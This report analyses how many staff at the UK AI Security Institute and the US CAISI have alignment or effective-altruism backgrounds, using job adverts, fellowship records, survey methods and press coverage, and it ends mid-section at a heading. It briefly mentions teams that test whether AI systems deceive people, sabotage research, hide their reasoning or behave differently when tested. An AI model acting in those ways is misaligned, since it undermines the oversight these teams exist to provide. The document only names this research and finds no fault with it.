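| Societal Impacts (engineer) | Optional | Python, plus data, machine-learning or web engineering | None |

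The Alignment Red Team, which tests whether AI systems would deceive people or sabotage research, has the strictest requirement. The AI Security Institute's *(Alignment) Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advert lists at least one substantial project in "AI safety, security or alignment" as essential, so a security specialist could get the job without an alignment background. The team considers familiarity with alignment research, and professional experience of alignment or evaluations, highly desirable but not essential.

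Staff also move between teams, so a person's current post is weak evidence of their background. According to MATS's *UK AISI Alignment Red Team*, the red team's acting lead, Robert Kirk, most recently worked on safeguards against misuse.

The AI Security Institute's Model Transparency team studies whether AI systems hide their reasoning or behave differently during tests. In its *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advert, the team asks for expertise in technical AI safety or broader experience with advanced language models. For research scientists, it calls training through MATS or a similar programme a "useful signal". Research engineers need strong software skills and experience running language models, and their list of extras mentions safety only as one possible subject for open-source work. Two people hired through the same advert could therefore have quite different backgrounds.

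This is the only one of the six teams that names possible collaborators from the alignment community: METR (an evaluation organisation) and FAR (which does AI safety research). That shows a working relationship, but not that any of the team used to work at either organisation. Geoffrey Irving was advising the team when the advert appeared. The institute's careers page now lists him as a former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as a former research director.

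The AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team* advert, for a team that attacks the safeguards of AI models, mentions alignment or control experience only among what strong candidates "may also have". Its main criteria would suit a machine-learning researcher from almost any university or company. Some alignment researchers would also meet them, so it is hard to tell from the advert how many of the team's staff come from alignment.

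The cyber team recruits from a different profession. The AI Security Institute's *Cybersecurity Engineer* advert requires experience in at least one kind of security testing, such as breaking into systems with the owner's permission or designing hacking competitions. Its three example candidates are a penetration tester, an engineer at a security training platform, and a researcher who looks for software flaws. Applicants must have a "strong interest" in making AI safer, but they don't need to have worked on it before. The institute's general call for applicants to the team, *Expression of Interest- Cyber & Autonomous Systems Team*, invites security experts and software engineers and does not ask for AI safety experience.

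The chemical and biological team is even further from the alignment community. The AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist (Virologist), Chem-Bio* advert requires a doctorate in a relevant field or equivalent experience, but the virologist does not "need to be a machine learning researcher". The post also requires Developed Vetting, a high level of security clearance for which applicants typically need about ten years' residence in the UK. The institute limited two software engineering posts on the team to UK nationals. These rules exclude most alignment researchers from abroad, although the institute is generally open to other nationalities in technical roles. But the team also employs machine-learning researchers, some of whom could have an alignment background.

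Societal Impacts studies harms such as crime, manipulation and damage to psychological wellbeing. The AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer* advert lists AI safety among several optional specialisms, including economics, criminology and cognitive science. A computational social scientist seems at least as likely to get the job as an alignment researcher.

These differences suggest that the share of staff from AI alignment is highest in the Alignment Red Team and Model Transparency and lowest in the cyber and chemical-biological teams, but they do not give a percentage for any team.

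### From an advert to a hire

Teams do not always hire the person they describe in their adverts. The Model Transparency team encourages people to apply even if they are unsure whether they meet its criteria, and the institute may consider applicants who narrowly miss out on one post for another. A team that asks for safety experience could hire a physicist, and the cyber team could hire an alignment researcher who enters hacking competitions.

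Descriptions of existing staff are better evidence. According to its advert, the cyber team has members from organisations such as Meta, Amazon, Palantir, the trading firm Jane Street and DSTL, the government's defence laboratory. None of these is an alignment or effective altruism organisation. But the institute chose those names to attract applicants and gave no numbers, so people from alignment organisations could also be on the team.

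Other descriptions are too general for comparing teams. The Model Transparency and Misuse Red Team adverts both mention colleagues from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and top universities, in almost the same words, but both sentences refer to technical staff across the institute.

The wording about motivation in job adverts can also mislead. The Alignment Red Team likes applicants to choose projects by their potential impact, feasibility and relative novelty. Effective altruists often rank causes in a similar way, by scale, tractability and neglectedness. But any research manager might use such criteria, so treating them as a sign of effective altruism would repeat the main error of the broad count.

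Copies of adverts on other websites can contain errors or omissions. Built In, a commercial job site, labelled the Alignment Red Team post "Junior", although the team was open to researchers from junior to principal level, and listed the institute's size as "0 Employees". Another site's copy of the Model Transparency advert left out the lists of requirements, including the line about MATS. Someone coding the advert from that copy would not have known that the team values alignment training.

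The opportunities board on the Effective Altruism website listed what appears to be the same post with a closing date of "Sunday 25 May 2026", which was a Monday. The institute's own advert gave 7 June. The board carries a warning that AI generated its text. It also lists a software engineering job on the chemical and biological team, so an advert's appearance there is not a sign that the team wants people from the alignment community.

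### American technical and policy posts

The US centre does not seem to have published a similar account of where its technical and policy staff come from, so its job adverts are the nearest equivalent. They also show that the two groups can be hard to separate.

CAISI's Partnerships team sought a social scientist to manage its relations with AI companies and deliver technical guidelines. According to a copy of the advert, CAISI wanted a degree in behavioural or social science, a year of senior experience managing major programmes or policy issues, and experience of negotiating formal partnerships. An experienced federal official would meet these requirements better than most alignment researchers would. But CAISI also sought a computer scientist for the same team, to develop guidelines on evaluation and security. The computer scientist would count as a policy employee by team but not by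 profession.

The requirements for technical posts also vary:

- For a specialist in AI and hacking, CAISI required a current top-secret clearance with access to classified intelligence. That favours people who already work in or for the national security agencies.
- For evaluations of biological AI models, CAISI wanted research experience with such models and an understanding of biosecurity.
- For its Applied Systems team, CAISI wanted experience of evaluating AI systems and a record of peer-reviewed papers. Many alignment researchers could meet both requirements.

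Both the American and British institutes look for specialists to fill their biology and hacking posts. The American clearance rule is stricter than the British one for the virologist post, because the UK institute will sponsor applicants who do not already have clearance. The stricter rule probably makes the American hacking post less accessible to people from alignment organisations.

American applicants can also count unpaid and volunteer work as experience. Someone might qualify through unpaid alignment research, which the employment count would usually miss.

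The centre's job adverts are already out of date. On a page last updated on 30 September, NIST (2026) stated that neither the Partnerships team nor the Frontier Assessment team was hiring. People can also join without a federal job. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* mentions guest researcher arrangements, so anyone comparing technical and policy staff must decide whether to count guests as technical staff.

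### Combining the groups

An overall share is a weighted average of the shares in each group:

overall share = sum over all groups of (group's share of staff × share of that group with the background)

In a hypothetical institute, 30 of 100 technical staff (30%) and 8 of 80 other staff (10%) have an alignment background. The overall share is 38 of 180, or about 21%, which is the average of the two percentages weighted by group size.

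The overall share depends on the mix of roles as well as on staff backgrounds. If the institute had only 20 other staff, with the same 10% share, the overall share would be 27% (32 of 120). Moving finance or communications work to another department could raise the alignment share even if the institute hired no new researchers.

The same formula works for individual teams. The AI Security Institute has said its chemical and biological team has around 20 people. The table below uses that figure, but its other numbers are invented.

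| Group | Staff | With an alignment background | Share of group | Contribution to overall share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and model transparency | 25 | 18 | 72% | 10.0 points |
| Safeguards | 15 | 6 | 40% | 3.3 points |
| Cyber | 25 | 3 | 12% | 1.7 points |
| Chemical and biological | 20 | 1 | 5% | 0.6 points |
| Societal effects | 15 | 2 | 13% | 1.1 points |
| Policy, operations and strategy | 80 | 8 | 10% | 4.4 points |
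| Whole institute | 180 | 38 | 21% | 21.1 points |

No group has a share close to the overall 21%. The share is much higher among alignment staff and lower among virologists, so someone who dealt with only one of these groups would misjudge the overall figure.

The table also shows that better information would help most for policy, operations and strategy staff, the group outsiders know least about. If the true share in the alignment and model transparency group were 20 percentage points lower, the overall share would fall by about 3 points. An error of the same size for policy, operations and strategy staff would move it by about 9 points, because that group is more than three times as large. If nothing were known about their backgrounds, the overall share could be anywhere from 17% to 61%. Assuming that they are no more likely than technical staff to come from alignment would lower the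 upper limit to 30%.

Different mixes of staff can reverse a comparison between two institutes. Suppose a smaller institute has 25 technical staff, 7 of whom (28%) have an alignment background, and 5 other staff, none of whom do. The share with an alignment background is lower than at the larger institute in both groups, but higher overall, at 23% against 21%. Anyone comparing the US centre with the much larger UK institute would therefore need separate figures for technical and other staff.

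## Fellowship records and surveys from the communities

Training programmes have sent alignment researchers to the UK institute, but no programme seems to have published how many. The clearest evidence comes from MATS, which identifies three alumni who have worked there. It describes one as current staff and one as a former employee, and lists the third on an undated page. Surveys of the alignment and effective altruism communities mostly collect information about members' jobs, so they don't show which of an institute's staff belong to either community.

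### What the programmes count

MATS fellows spend 12 weeks on research with a mentor and can apply for another 6 to 12 months of funding. MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* reports 631 participants since late 2021. It lists 24 employers that have hired alumni, including the UK institute but not the US centre, and doesn't give the number hired by each.

Two other programmes bring people into AI safety jobs. ARENA runs a full-time course in London, lasting up to five weeks, that teaches machine learning skills for safety work. LASR Labs helps people publish a safety paper and move into a technical job.

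| Programme and date | Group counted | Outcome | Number at the UK institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, early to mid-2024 | 72 alumni who answered a survey | 78% in alignment or control work, including independent research | Not given |
| MATS, December 2024 | 18 of 36 people from a four-month extension | 61% working full-time on AI safety | Not given |
| MATS, autumn 2025 | Alumni who finished before 2025 | 80% working on AI safety or security | Included in a total of 200+ for several employers |
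| MATS, 2026 | Alumni of a programme with 631 participants | 75% working in alignment, transparency or security | Not given |
| ARENA, February 2026 | 29 participants | 4 in hiring processes | Employers not named |
| ARENA, June 2026 | 26 participants | 6 with confirmed full-time jobs | Employers not named |
| LASR Labs, call for winter 2027 | Alumni of earlier cohorts | 90% went on to AI safety or security work | Not given |

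A small share of a programme's alumni can be a large share of one institute's staff, which none of these percentages measures. If 1% of MATS's 631 participants worked at the UK institute, they would make up about six of its 100 or so technical staff. If 4% did, they would make up about 25. Either number would be consistent with 75% of alumni working in the field.

MATS came closest to giving a useful figure in its autumn 2025 call for applications, where it reported more than 200 alumni at eight named organisations "and more". The UK institute was one of the eight, but the total doesn't show how many alumni worked there.

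MATS's own totals are also hard to compare. It reported more than 450 researchers in its autumn 2025 call but 446 in its later call for summer 2026. A running total cannot fall, so MATS either changed whom it counted or rounded the earlier figure up.

"Working on AI safety" is a much broader category than "hired by a safety organisation". Of the 18 people whom MATS followed up in December 2024, 61% (11 people) were working full-time on AI safety. That 61% consists of 33% who were doing independent research, 22% who were studying for a PhD and 6% (one person) who had a job at a technical safety organisation. Elsewhere in the same report, MATS says that about 17%, which would be three people, found work at established organisations.

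The figures also differ in whether they include past jobs. LASR Labs counts people who "have gone on to work" in the field, including any who have since left. MATS's 75% refers to people working in the field now, but its list of employers covers everyone from MATS they ever hired.

### Who gets the credit for a hire

The programmes have an interest in reporting success, since they use these figures to attract applicants and funders. ARENA describes the outcomes of its June 2026 course as an "exceptional return into the AI safety talent pool". Six of the 26 participants had confirmed full-time jobs, but ARENA says all six had accepted them before the course began. Another six were in hiring processes, and ARENA credits the course with two of those.

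Those six would still have ARENA on their CVs, so a count of staff backgrounds would include them even though the course did not lead to their jobs. Eight of the 26 had worked in AI safety or held a fellowship before they arrived. The programme's influence and its alumni's backgrounds therefore need separate figures.

MATS faces the same problem, and its chief executive, Ryan Kidd, says it tries to speed up careers more than to convert people to the field. In his EA Forum profile and comments, *Ryan Kidd*, he writes that many of the applicants MATS rejects are already proficient researchers or engineers. He thinks an independent analysis would "obviously" be better than one by a programme or its funders, but warns that a good one would need people with expertise in AI safety strategy, which is scarce.

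Several programmes can legitimately count the same person. The 80,000 Hours job board advertises both ARENA and the institute's vacancies. Someone could find ARENA there, take the course, get a place at MATS, and then find a job at the institute on the same board. Adding up the programmes' figures would count that person three times, once each for 80,000 Hours, ARENA and MATS.

Suppose eight staff attended MATS, seven attended ARENA and five attended LASR Labs. These figures add up to 20, but if three of the staff attended exactly two programmes and one attended all three, there are only 20 − 3 − 2 = 15 different people. Correcting for this overlap requires a list of names, or a count by someone who has seen the names.

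Governance fellowships, such as those at GovAI and Horizon, should be counted separately because they train people for policy posts, which the technical programmes mostly don't. There seems to be no public figure for how many staff at either institute came through these fellowships or 80,000 Hours.

A place at MATS is not enough to show an alignment background either. The programme now has tracks in technical safety research, governance, biological risk, computer security and founding new organisations. If a fellow from the biological track joined the UK institute's chemical and biological team, it would be wrong to count them as an alignment researcher. Anyone classifying staff needs to know each fellow's track and research project.

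ARENA is harder to classify. It is full-time, but it is a taught course in which participants do only short projects of their own, so under the rules used here it fits the broad count better than the employment count. It also teaches Inspect, the UK institute's testing software, which may help graduates get jobs there, but experience with Inspect would not show that someone had studied alignment.

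### Three alumni and an ageing directory

MATS's public pages identify these three people:

| Person | Connection with the UK institute | MATS cohort | Use in a count of current staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph Bloom | Head of Model Transparency | 5.0 | Include, after checking that he is still in post |
| Jay Bailey | Former employee | Not given | Exclude |
| Alan Cooney | Led the Autonomous Systems team | Autumn 2022 | Check first, because the page is undated |

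The MATS alumni profiles and testimonials include at least one or two current staff, who make up at most 2% of the technical staff. This is a very low minimum, because MATS chose which alumni to feature and had no reason to include everyone at the institute. The selection probably favours senior people, whose careers promote the programme better.

The three careers also show why job titles in directories need checking. MATS's page lists Bailey's employer as Arcadia Impact, but the biography beneath describes him as a former institute employee looking for a way to contribute to technical AI safety. The biography may be older than the heading. MATS's *Alan Cooney* still uses the institute's old name, and it places Cooney in the autumn 2022 cohort but then describes the summer 2022 programme.

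Cooney was an investment consultant and founded a start-up before he worked in AI safety. If his MATS project was on alignment, he qualifies under the employment count, though a short fellowship is little evidence of how he spent most of his working life. Counting years of alignment work would distinguish him from someone like Geoffrey Irving.

Bloom's role may matter beyond adding one person to the headcount. The advert for his team favoured research applicants with MATS training, so former fellows may help bring in more former fellows. But the advert alone doesn't prove that he asked for this preference or that it led to any hires.

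Some alumni of the programmes join the institute, and some institute staff speak or mentor at the programmes. Bloom and a colleague, Shannon Yang, gave careers talks at an earlier ARENA course, and Yang returned for the course in early 2026. Institute staff also mentor at MATS. Searching a programme's website for the institute's name will therefore turn up mentors and speakers as well as alumni, not necessarily all of whom trained there.

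Even a complete and current MATS directory would leave out most of the field. Kidd estimates that AI safety has the equivalent of 2,000 to 4,000 full-time workers. If three-quarters of MATS's 631 participants still work in it, they make up about 12% to 24% of the total. Wider directories, such as AI Watch, which lists people and organisations in AI safety, could cover some of the rest. A coder using them should record when each entry last changed and confirm the person's job from another source.

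### What alumni surveys leave out

MATS's 2024 survey was answered by 72 alumni of its first four programmes, a response rate of 46%, which implies a total of about 157 alumni. Of those who answered, 49% were working or interning on alignment or control, and another 29% were doing independent alignment research.

People who had left the field may have been less likely to answer. The true share would be 36% rather than 78% if none of the other 85 alumni did alignment work, and 90% if all of them did. The share with a job or internship in alignment or control could likewise range from 22% to 77%.

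MATS promised at the time to research where every former participant worked, noting that this information was usually public. The results would be much more useful than the survey because they would show how many alumni had joined each institute, regardless of who chose to reply.

A second survey, in the third quarter of 2025, drew answers from 123 of the roughly 450 researchers MATS had trained by then, or about 27%. According to an unsigned analysis of the survey, engaged and successful alumni were more likely to take part.

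The employer figures in that analysis look unreliable. The main table lists 94% of one cohort's 18 respondents at AI safety organisations and 100% at frontier AI companies. Someone doing safety research at a company could count in both categories, but the text gives the share at safety organisations as only "50–80%+" across cohorts. The survey also recorded whether people worked in government, which would include both institutes, but the main table omits that category.

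### Estimating people who are on neither list

If researchers had two lists of institute staff with an alignment background, they could use the overlap to estimate how many people both lists missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and count how many marked fish are in a second catch.

Suppose a search of fellowship records finds 12 current staff, a search of research papers finds 15, and six people appear on both lists. The paper search found six of the 12 people on the fellowship list, or half. If it also found half of everyone with the background, the total must be 15 / 0.5 = 30. In general:

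estimated total = (number on list A × number on list B) / number on both lists

The two lists contain 12 + 15 − 6 = 21 different people, so the estimate implies that nine more are on neither list. If an institute had 100 technical staff and the search covered all of them, the share would rise from the 21% found to an estimated 30%.

Small lists make the result imprecise. A standard correction for small numbers gives (13 × 16 / 7) − 1, or about 29 people, with a standard error of about five. The 95% interval runs from 21, the number of people already found, to about 39. Mistakes in matching names would also change the result. If one of the six matches were really two people with similar names, the overlap would fall to five and the simple estimate would rise from 30 to 36.

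The method assumes that being on one list does not make a person more likely to be on the other. That is doubtful here, because researchers with a public profile are easier to find in every kind of record. The lists therefore overlap more than they would by chance, which makes the estimate too low.

Suppose the true total is 40, of whom 20 are easy to find and 20 are not:

| Group | People | Found in fellowship records | Found in papers | Expected on both |
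|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to find | 20 | 10 | 12 | 6.0 |
| Hard to find | 20 | 2 | 3 | 0.3 |
| All | 40 | 12 | 15 | 6.3 |

Within each group, the two searches are independent. But they still find 12 and 15 people, with about 6 in both, so a researcher who couldn't see the groups would again estimate about 30 and miss ten people. The method partly corrects for incomplete lists, but it cannot account for a group whose members almost never appear in public.

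Lists can also overlap too little. Few people probably attend both a technical fellowship and a governance fellowship, because the two prepare people for different jobs. If a list of 12 from one and a list of 15 from the other shared only two names, the formula would give 90, which is implausibly high when the searches had found only 25 people with that background. Researchers should run the calculation separately for technical and policy staff and, if they can find a third list, use it to test whether some pairs of lists overlap more than others.

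The dates of the lists also matter, because a person who left before the second list began could not appear on it, which would shrink the overlap and raise the estimate. The public records of MATS and ARENA can't yet be used for this calculation, since one names only three people and the other doesn't name participants' employers.

### How far the two communities overlap

The alumni surveys cover alignment work and careers, but their published results don't include a question about effective altruism, so they can't show how many alignment researchers are also effective altruists.

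One of the 29 participants (3%) in ARENA's early 2026 course worked in effective altruism field-building, which means helping the movement to grow. This figure is based on jobs rather than beliefs, so it may miss effective altruists among the software engineers and students on the course. A broad count could include every participant, because ARENA thanks Coefficient Giving for funding the programme.

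Kidd is a clearer case of overlap, because he lists himself as an organiser of a university effective altruism group from 2018 to 2021. But one person's history isn't evidence about the hundreds of past MATS fellows.

A survey of effective altruists could show what share of them work at an institute, but not what share of the institute's staff they make up. Suppose 2,000 effective altruists answered and 20 of them, or 1%, worked at the UK institute. If all 20 were technical staff, they would make up about 20% of the institute's technical team, and others who hadn't answered could raise that share.

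The results of such a survey also depend on how people hear about it. An invitation on the EA Forum reaches active members more easily than people who have drifted away or avoid calling themselves effective altruists. A survey sent through alignment programmes would reach recent trainees more easily than people who came from an AI company or a university department.

Separate surveys of alignment backgrounds and effective altruism cannot show how many staff belong to both groups, even if each survey is accurate. If 35% of an institute's staff had an alignment background and 20% were effective altruists, the share in both groups could be anything from 0% to 20%, and the share in at least one would be between 35% and 55%. Narrowing these ranges requires asking the same people both questions.

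### A confidential survey of staff

Even an anonymous survey may leave some staff afraid to answer honestly. Randomised response, a method that Stanley Warner introduced in 1965, protects them by adding chance to each answer. An outside body could run it like this:

1. Each employee draws a card in private. On 70% of the cards the instruction is to answer truthfully, and on the other 30% it is to give the opposite answer.
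2. The employee answers yes or no to the question "Do you consider yourself an effective altruist?" and returns the card without showing it to anyone.
3. The outside body counts the answers and publishes only the total.

Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" is true, but the proportions on the cards are known, so the total still carries information. Members who answer truthfully say yes, and so do non-members who draw the other card:

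share saying yes = 0.7 × true share + 0.3 × (1 − true share) = 0.3 + 0.4 × true share

If all 100 staff at an institute take part and 46 say yes, the estimated true share is (0.46 − 0.3) / 0.4, or 40%.

Everyone takes part, so the cards are the only source of uncertainty. The standard error of the share saying yes is the square root of 0.7 × 0.3 / 100, or about 4.6 percentage points. Dividing by 0.4 gives a standard error of about 11 points for the true share, so the 95% interval is roughly 18% to 62%.

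That is a wide range for a survey in which everyone takes part. Randomised response is worth this loss of precision only when fear would otherwise distort the answers. If everyone would answer honestly, a direct question would be better because it would give the exact share. But if 40 of the 100 staff were effective altruists and half of them denied it, a direct survey would report 20%, with no sign of the error.

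The institute could get a more precise result by using more truthful cards, at the cost of some privacy. These figures assume 100 staff and a true share of 40%:

| Cards with the truthful instruction | Standard error | Chance that a person who says yes is an effective altruist |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 24 points | 50% |
| 70% | 11 points | 61% |
| 80% | 7 points | 73% |
| 90% | 4 points | 86% |

At 70%, a yes raises the chance that someone is a member from 40% to 61%, and a no lowers it to 22%. Each answer still reveals something about membership, so the outside body should avoid attaching names to the answers.

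The method works badly in a small institute. With 30 staff, the standard error would be 21 percentage points. It also works badly when the true share is low. If 5% of 100 staff were effective altruists, the expected share saying yes would be 32%, and chance could easily push it below 30%, which would give a negative estimate.

Cautious staff might also ignore the cards and always say no. If ten of the 100 did so, and they were as likely as their colleagues to be effective altruists, the expected share saying yes would fall from 46% to 41.4%, and the estimate would fall from 40% to 28.5%. Explaining the method and letting staff inspect the cards would probably help, especially if an organisation they trust ran the survey.

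Alignment research is ordinary work experience, so the survey could include a direct question about it. Researchers could then estimate the share of effective altruists among staff with and without an alignment background. But if only 30 staff had that background, the estimate for that group would again have a standard error of 21 points, too large to tell a modest overlap from a very large one.

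The outside body could test whether people follow the cards by first using them for a harmless question, such as whether someone joined in the past year, and comparing the result with payroll records. With 100 staff, however, the test would detect only widespread cheating, because ten people who always said no would shift the result by about as much as the cards do by chance.

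## Press reports and political claims

Reporters have linked a few named people at the institutes to effective altruism, often on weak evidence. The American officials who attacked the movement in 2026 were mostly referring to AI companies and campaigners, so their claims provide little information about who works at the US centre.

Three press reports describe staff directly. In October 2023, Byline Times published The Citizens' investigation of the UK taskforce. In March 2024, VentureBeat reported a staff protest over Paul Christiano, and in May 2026, The Indian Express reprinted the New York Times' account of the UK institute.

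| Report | Whom it describes | Basis for the description | Total number of staff | Source | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byline Times | Four taskforce members, two of them as effective altruists or close to the movement | Grants, advisory work, mentoring, a shared home, public support | None | The Citizens' own research | None from the science department |
| VentureBeat | Christiano | "Ties" to effective altruism and longtermism | None | At least two anonymous people | None by the time of publication |
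| The Indian Express | The whole UK institute | Type of earlier employer | Roughly 100 | Not stated | No accusation to answer |

### British reporting in 2023

The four people in the Byline Times article were the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the researcher David Krueger, Christiano, and Matt Clifford, vice-chair of the taskforce's advisory board. The Citizens tied only Krueger and Christiano to effective altruism.

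Byline Times reported that Krueger had received about $2.3 million from EA bodies, helped obtain Open Philanthropy's grant to Mila, and worked as a freelance career mentor for 80,000 Hours. The grants qualify him only for the broad count. The mentoring might qualify him for the employment count if 80,000 Hours paid him. He would not be in the strict count, because in 2023 he described himself as "EA-adjacent".

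The evidence on Christiano is stronger. Byline Times reported that he had supported effective altruism on the movement's platforms and on his blogs, and that he had been a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy. It did not quote the posts, so readers cannot tell whether he called himself a member or only praised the ideas. If he explicitly said he was a member, he would belong in the strict count. The advisory role would put him in the employment count if it was paid and Open Philanthropy described itself as part of the movement. Either finding would raise the EA figure for the US leaders of April 2024 from 0 of 7 to 1 of 7.

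The Citizens also noted that Christiano was living with Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, in 2017, when the funder gave $30 million to OpenAI, Christiano's employer at the time. It is fair to ask whether this was a conflict of interest, but the shared house is poor evidence of Christiano's philosophy.

Two of the four people profiled had alleged EA ties, but The Citizens chose people who raised concerns, so the profiles can't be used to estimate the share across the taskforce. A minister put the number of researchers at 14 that autumn. Krueger and Christiano made up 14% of the research team if both were among them, or 7% if one was an outside adviser.

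Byline Times also referred readers to a Politico story about the influence of "Silicon Valley doomers" on Rishi Sunak, then prime minister. Much of the British argument that year was about organisations rather than employees. Three of the taskforce's four new partners in September 2023 had funding from donors with ties to effective altruism, though this does not show who worked for the government. One of the three, the Center for AI Safety, had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy.

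Some of the evidence did concern recruitment. At an effective altruism conference in London in June 2023, Clifford encouraged anyone who cared about AI safety to join the government or go on secondment to it. Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk who does not identify as an effective altruist, said there had been a push to place people from such centres directly into policy jobs. An anonymous AI safety researcher said effective altruists were "scrambling" to join the taskforce.

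These accounts make it likely that some effective altruists applied, but none includes the number who applied or the number the taskforce hired. The government disputed that the movement had influenced its AI policy, and a spokesperson said Clifford was "not part of the core Effective Altruism movement". That wording does not rule out a looser connection, which only the broad count would include.

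### The protest over Christiano's appointment

VentureBeat reported that scientists and other staff at NIST had threatened to resign over Christiano's expected appointment to the new US institute. They reportedly feared that his association with effective altruism and longtermism would compromise the institute's objectivity.

The report relied on at least two anonymous people "with direct knowledge of the situation". VentureBeat did not say whether they worked at NIST or how many people had threatened to leave. Sceptical readers pointed out that two unhappy people might have been describing only themselves. Others replied that an employee could reasonably ask a reporter not to name their workplace, so that managers could not identify them. Both points are fair, so the protest may well have happened, but its size is unknown.

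Staff may also have objected to how Christiano was hired, whatever they thought of his philosophy. One source alleged that managers had rushed him through the hiring process without telling anyone, and the appointment reportedly came directly from Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary. Members of the House Science Committee from both parties had already complained, in December 2023, that NIST was not being open about research grants connected with the institute.

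Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, the only outside expert VentureBeat quoted, called Christiano "extremely qualified" for the institute's work on chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. He wrote on X that hiring someone quickly deserved praise because President Biden's executive order had set tight deadlines. But he understood why NIST scientists, who were used to methodical measurement, were uneasy about testing for hypothetical risks. He said it would be a shame if the appointment made the agency's best scientists quit.

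Raimondo announced Christiano's appointment the following month. The dispute concerned one leader, so it is almost no evidence of the share of effective altruists among the institute's other staff. If the protest was as broad as the headline's word "revolt" implied, many of NIST's existing scientists were probably not effective altruists.

### Two accurate descriptions of one person

In 2023 The Citizens described part of the British taskforce as a circle of effective altruists and people with ties to Google. According to The Indian Express, the New York Times described the institute's staff in 2026 as coming from "British intelligence agencies, academia and tech companies". Both descriptions could be accurate, because The Citizens classified people by their funders, friends and beliefs, while the Times classified them by their earlier employers.

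Someone can come from academia or a technology company and also have ties to AI alignment or effective altruism. Krueger was a Cambridge professor, so the New York Times' categories would place him in academia, while The Citizens placed him close to effective altruism because of his grants. Geoffrey Irving led an alignment team at Google DeepMind, so a newspaper could accurately call him a former technology worker without mentioning alignment.

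The newspaper's description is weak evidence against a very high share, because people from intelligence agencies are less likely than AI researchers to have come through alignment programmes. But the newspaper did not report how many staff came from each kind of employer, and most of the technical staff had joined since The Citizens' investigation.

Some staff told the New York Times that they had turned down multimillion-dollar pay packages for a government "tour of duty". Effective altruism could explain that choice, but so could patriotism or a greater interest in the work. Xander Davies, the 25-year-old American who leads one of the institute's red teams, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco after attending Harvard. This account does not show whether he has any connection with effective altruism.

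### The removal of Collin Burns

Collin Burns was appointed head of the US centre in April 2026 but soon lost the job, apparently because he had worked at Anthropic. This is the clearest case at either institute of someone who seems to have lost a job because of their background, but none of the accounts below connects him with effective altruism.

MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* repeats a Washington Post report that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Transformer also reports that the White House intervened, but attributes the decision only "in part" to hostility towards the company. At the time, the administration was in a separate dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had declared the company a supply chain risk.

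The Commerce Department gave a different account to the Daily Signal, a conservative news site. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the department selected Chris Fall as director while Burns was still being onboarded. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. The site corrected its story, which had originally said that Burns would leave the centre.

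The official account gives no reason for the department's change of mind, so it does not contradict the claim that Anthropic was the reason. The department could have chosen a new director because the White House objected to the first one. The anonymous accounts offer a plausible motive, and the timing fits, but no official seems to have confirmed that motive publicly.

The two versions differ on whether Burns ever took up the post. Transformer reports that he was director for four days, while the department says he had not finished joining. If the department is right, even a list of everyone the centre has hired might leave him out.

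His case also shows why ties to Anthropic need their own category. Ian Hogarth, the UK institute's chair, was an early investor in the company and sold his stake after joining the government, according to The Indian Express. Sam Bankman-Fried was another early investor, and Burns was an employee. Of the three, only Bankman-Fried can be counted as an effective altruist based on his public statements.

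### The American campaign in 2026

The attacks on effective altruism intensified in September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone and the heads of leading AI companies called for slower development. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Hegseth complained of "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, called the ideology "dangerous". An Economist leader, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *Effective altruism is this century’s biggest idea*, quotes a Pentagon pledge that the United States "will NEVER be an effective-altruist country".

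A White House memo followed later that month. Yáñez-Richards (2026), in *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA*, relays Axios' report that the memo's writers called effective altruism alarmist, globalist and cult-like. The memo's full text does not seem to be public. The quoted passages attack a doctrine and include no count of government employees in the movement and no rule for deciding who belongs to it.

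Forlini suggests that the label is vague because opponents of regulation were using it to discredit wider public anxiety about AI before that anxiety led to new laws. The Economist similarly complains in a leader that critics find it easier to attack the people than their argument. Counting staff requires a narrower label than the broad one that works best for this purpose.

Claims that effective altruists deliberately entered government are older and have better evidence of intent. In 2025, Fox News quoted an anonymous former defence official who accused Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, of "inserting personnel" who shared his fears about AI into government and contractor jobs. In the quoted remarks, the official named none of the people allegedly placed. But Fox News also quoted Matheny's 2017 speech to an effective altruism forum, in which he spoke of government openings "that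 we should be picking as effective altruists" and argued that even fairly junior posts could carry great influence.

Matheny's own words would put him in the strict count. They show that at least one prominent member wanted others to take government jobs, but not how many did. A RAND spokesperson replied that Matheny believed in a wide range of views and backgrounds and was interested in encouraging talented young people to enter public service. Matheny was not on the staff of either institute, and he had left the Biden White House by the middle of 2022, more than a year before the US institute existed.

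The philosopher Peter Singer answered the administration's attacks in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*. He argued that only the movement's concern with catastrophic risks had provoked the officials, and he pointed to its work on poverty and animal suffering. An institute accountant who gives a tenth of her salary to malaria charities could therefore be a committed effective altruist with no particular opinion about AI, and officials who use the label to mean "someone who fears AI" would leave her out of a count.

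Dossier's *What Is Effective Altruism—and Why Is It Awful?* claims that the movement's followers in AI are "identifiable" by their apocalyptic prophecies, hubris and claims of moral superiority. Counting everyone who worries about catastrophe would include far too many other people. A poll reported by Forlini found that 63% of Americans think AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, but effective altruists are a tiny minority. The rule would work even worse at institutes that pay people to study catastrophic risks.

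### Network maps and chains of links

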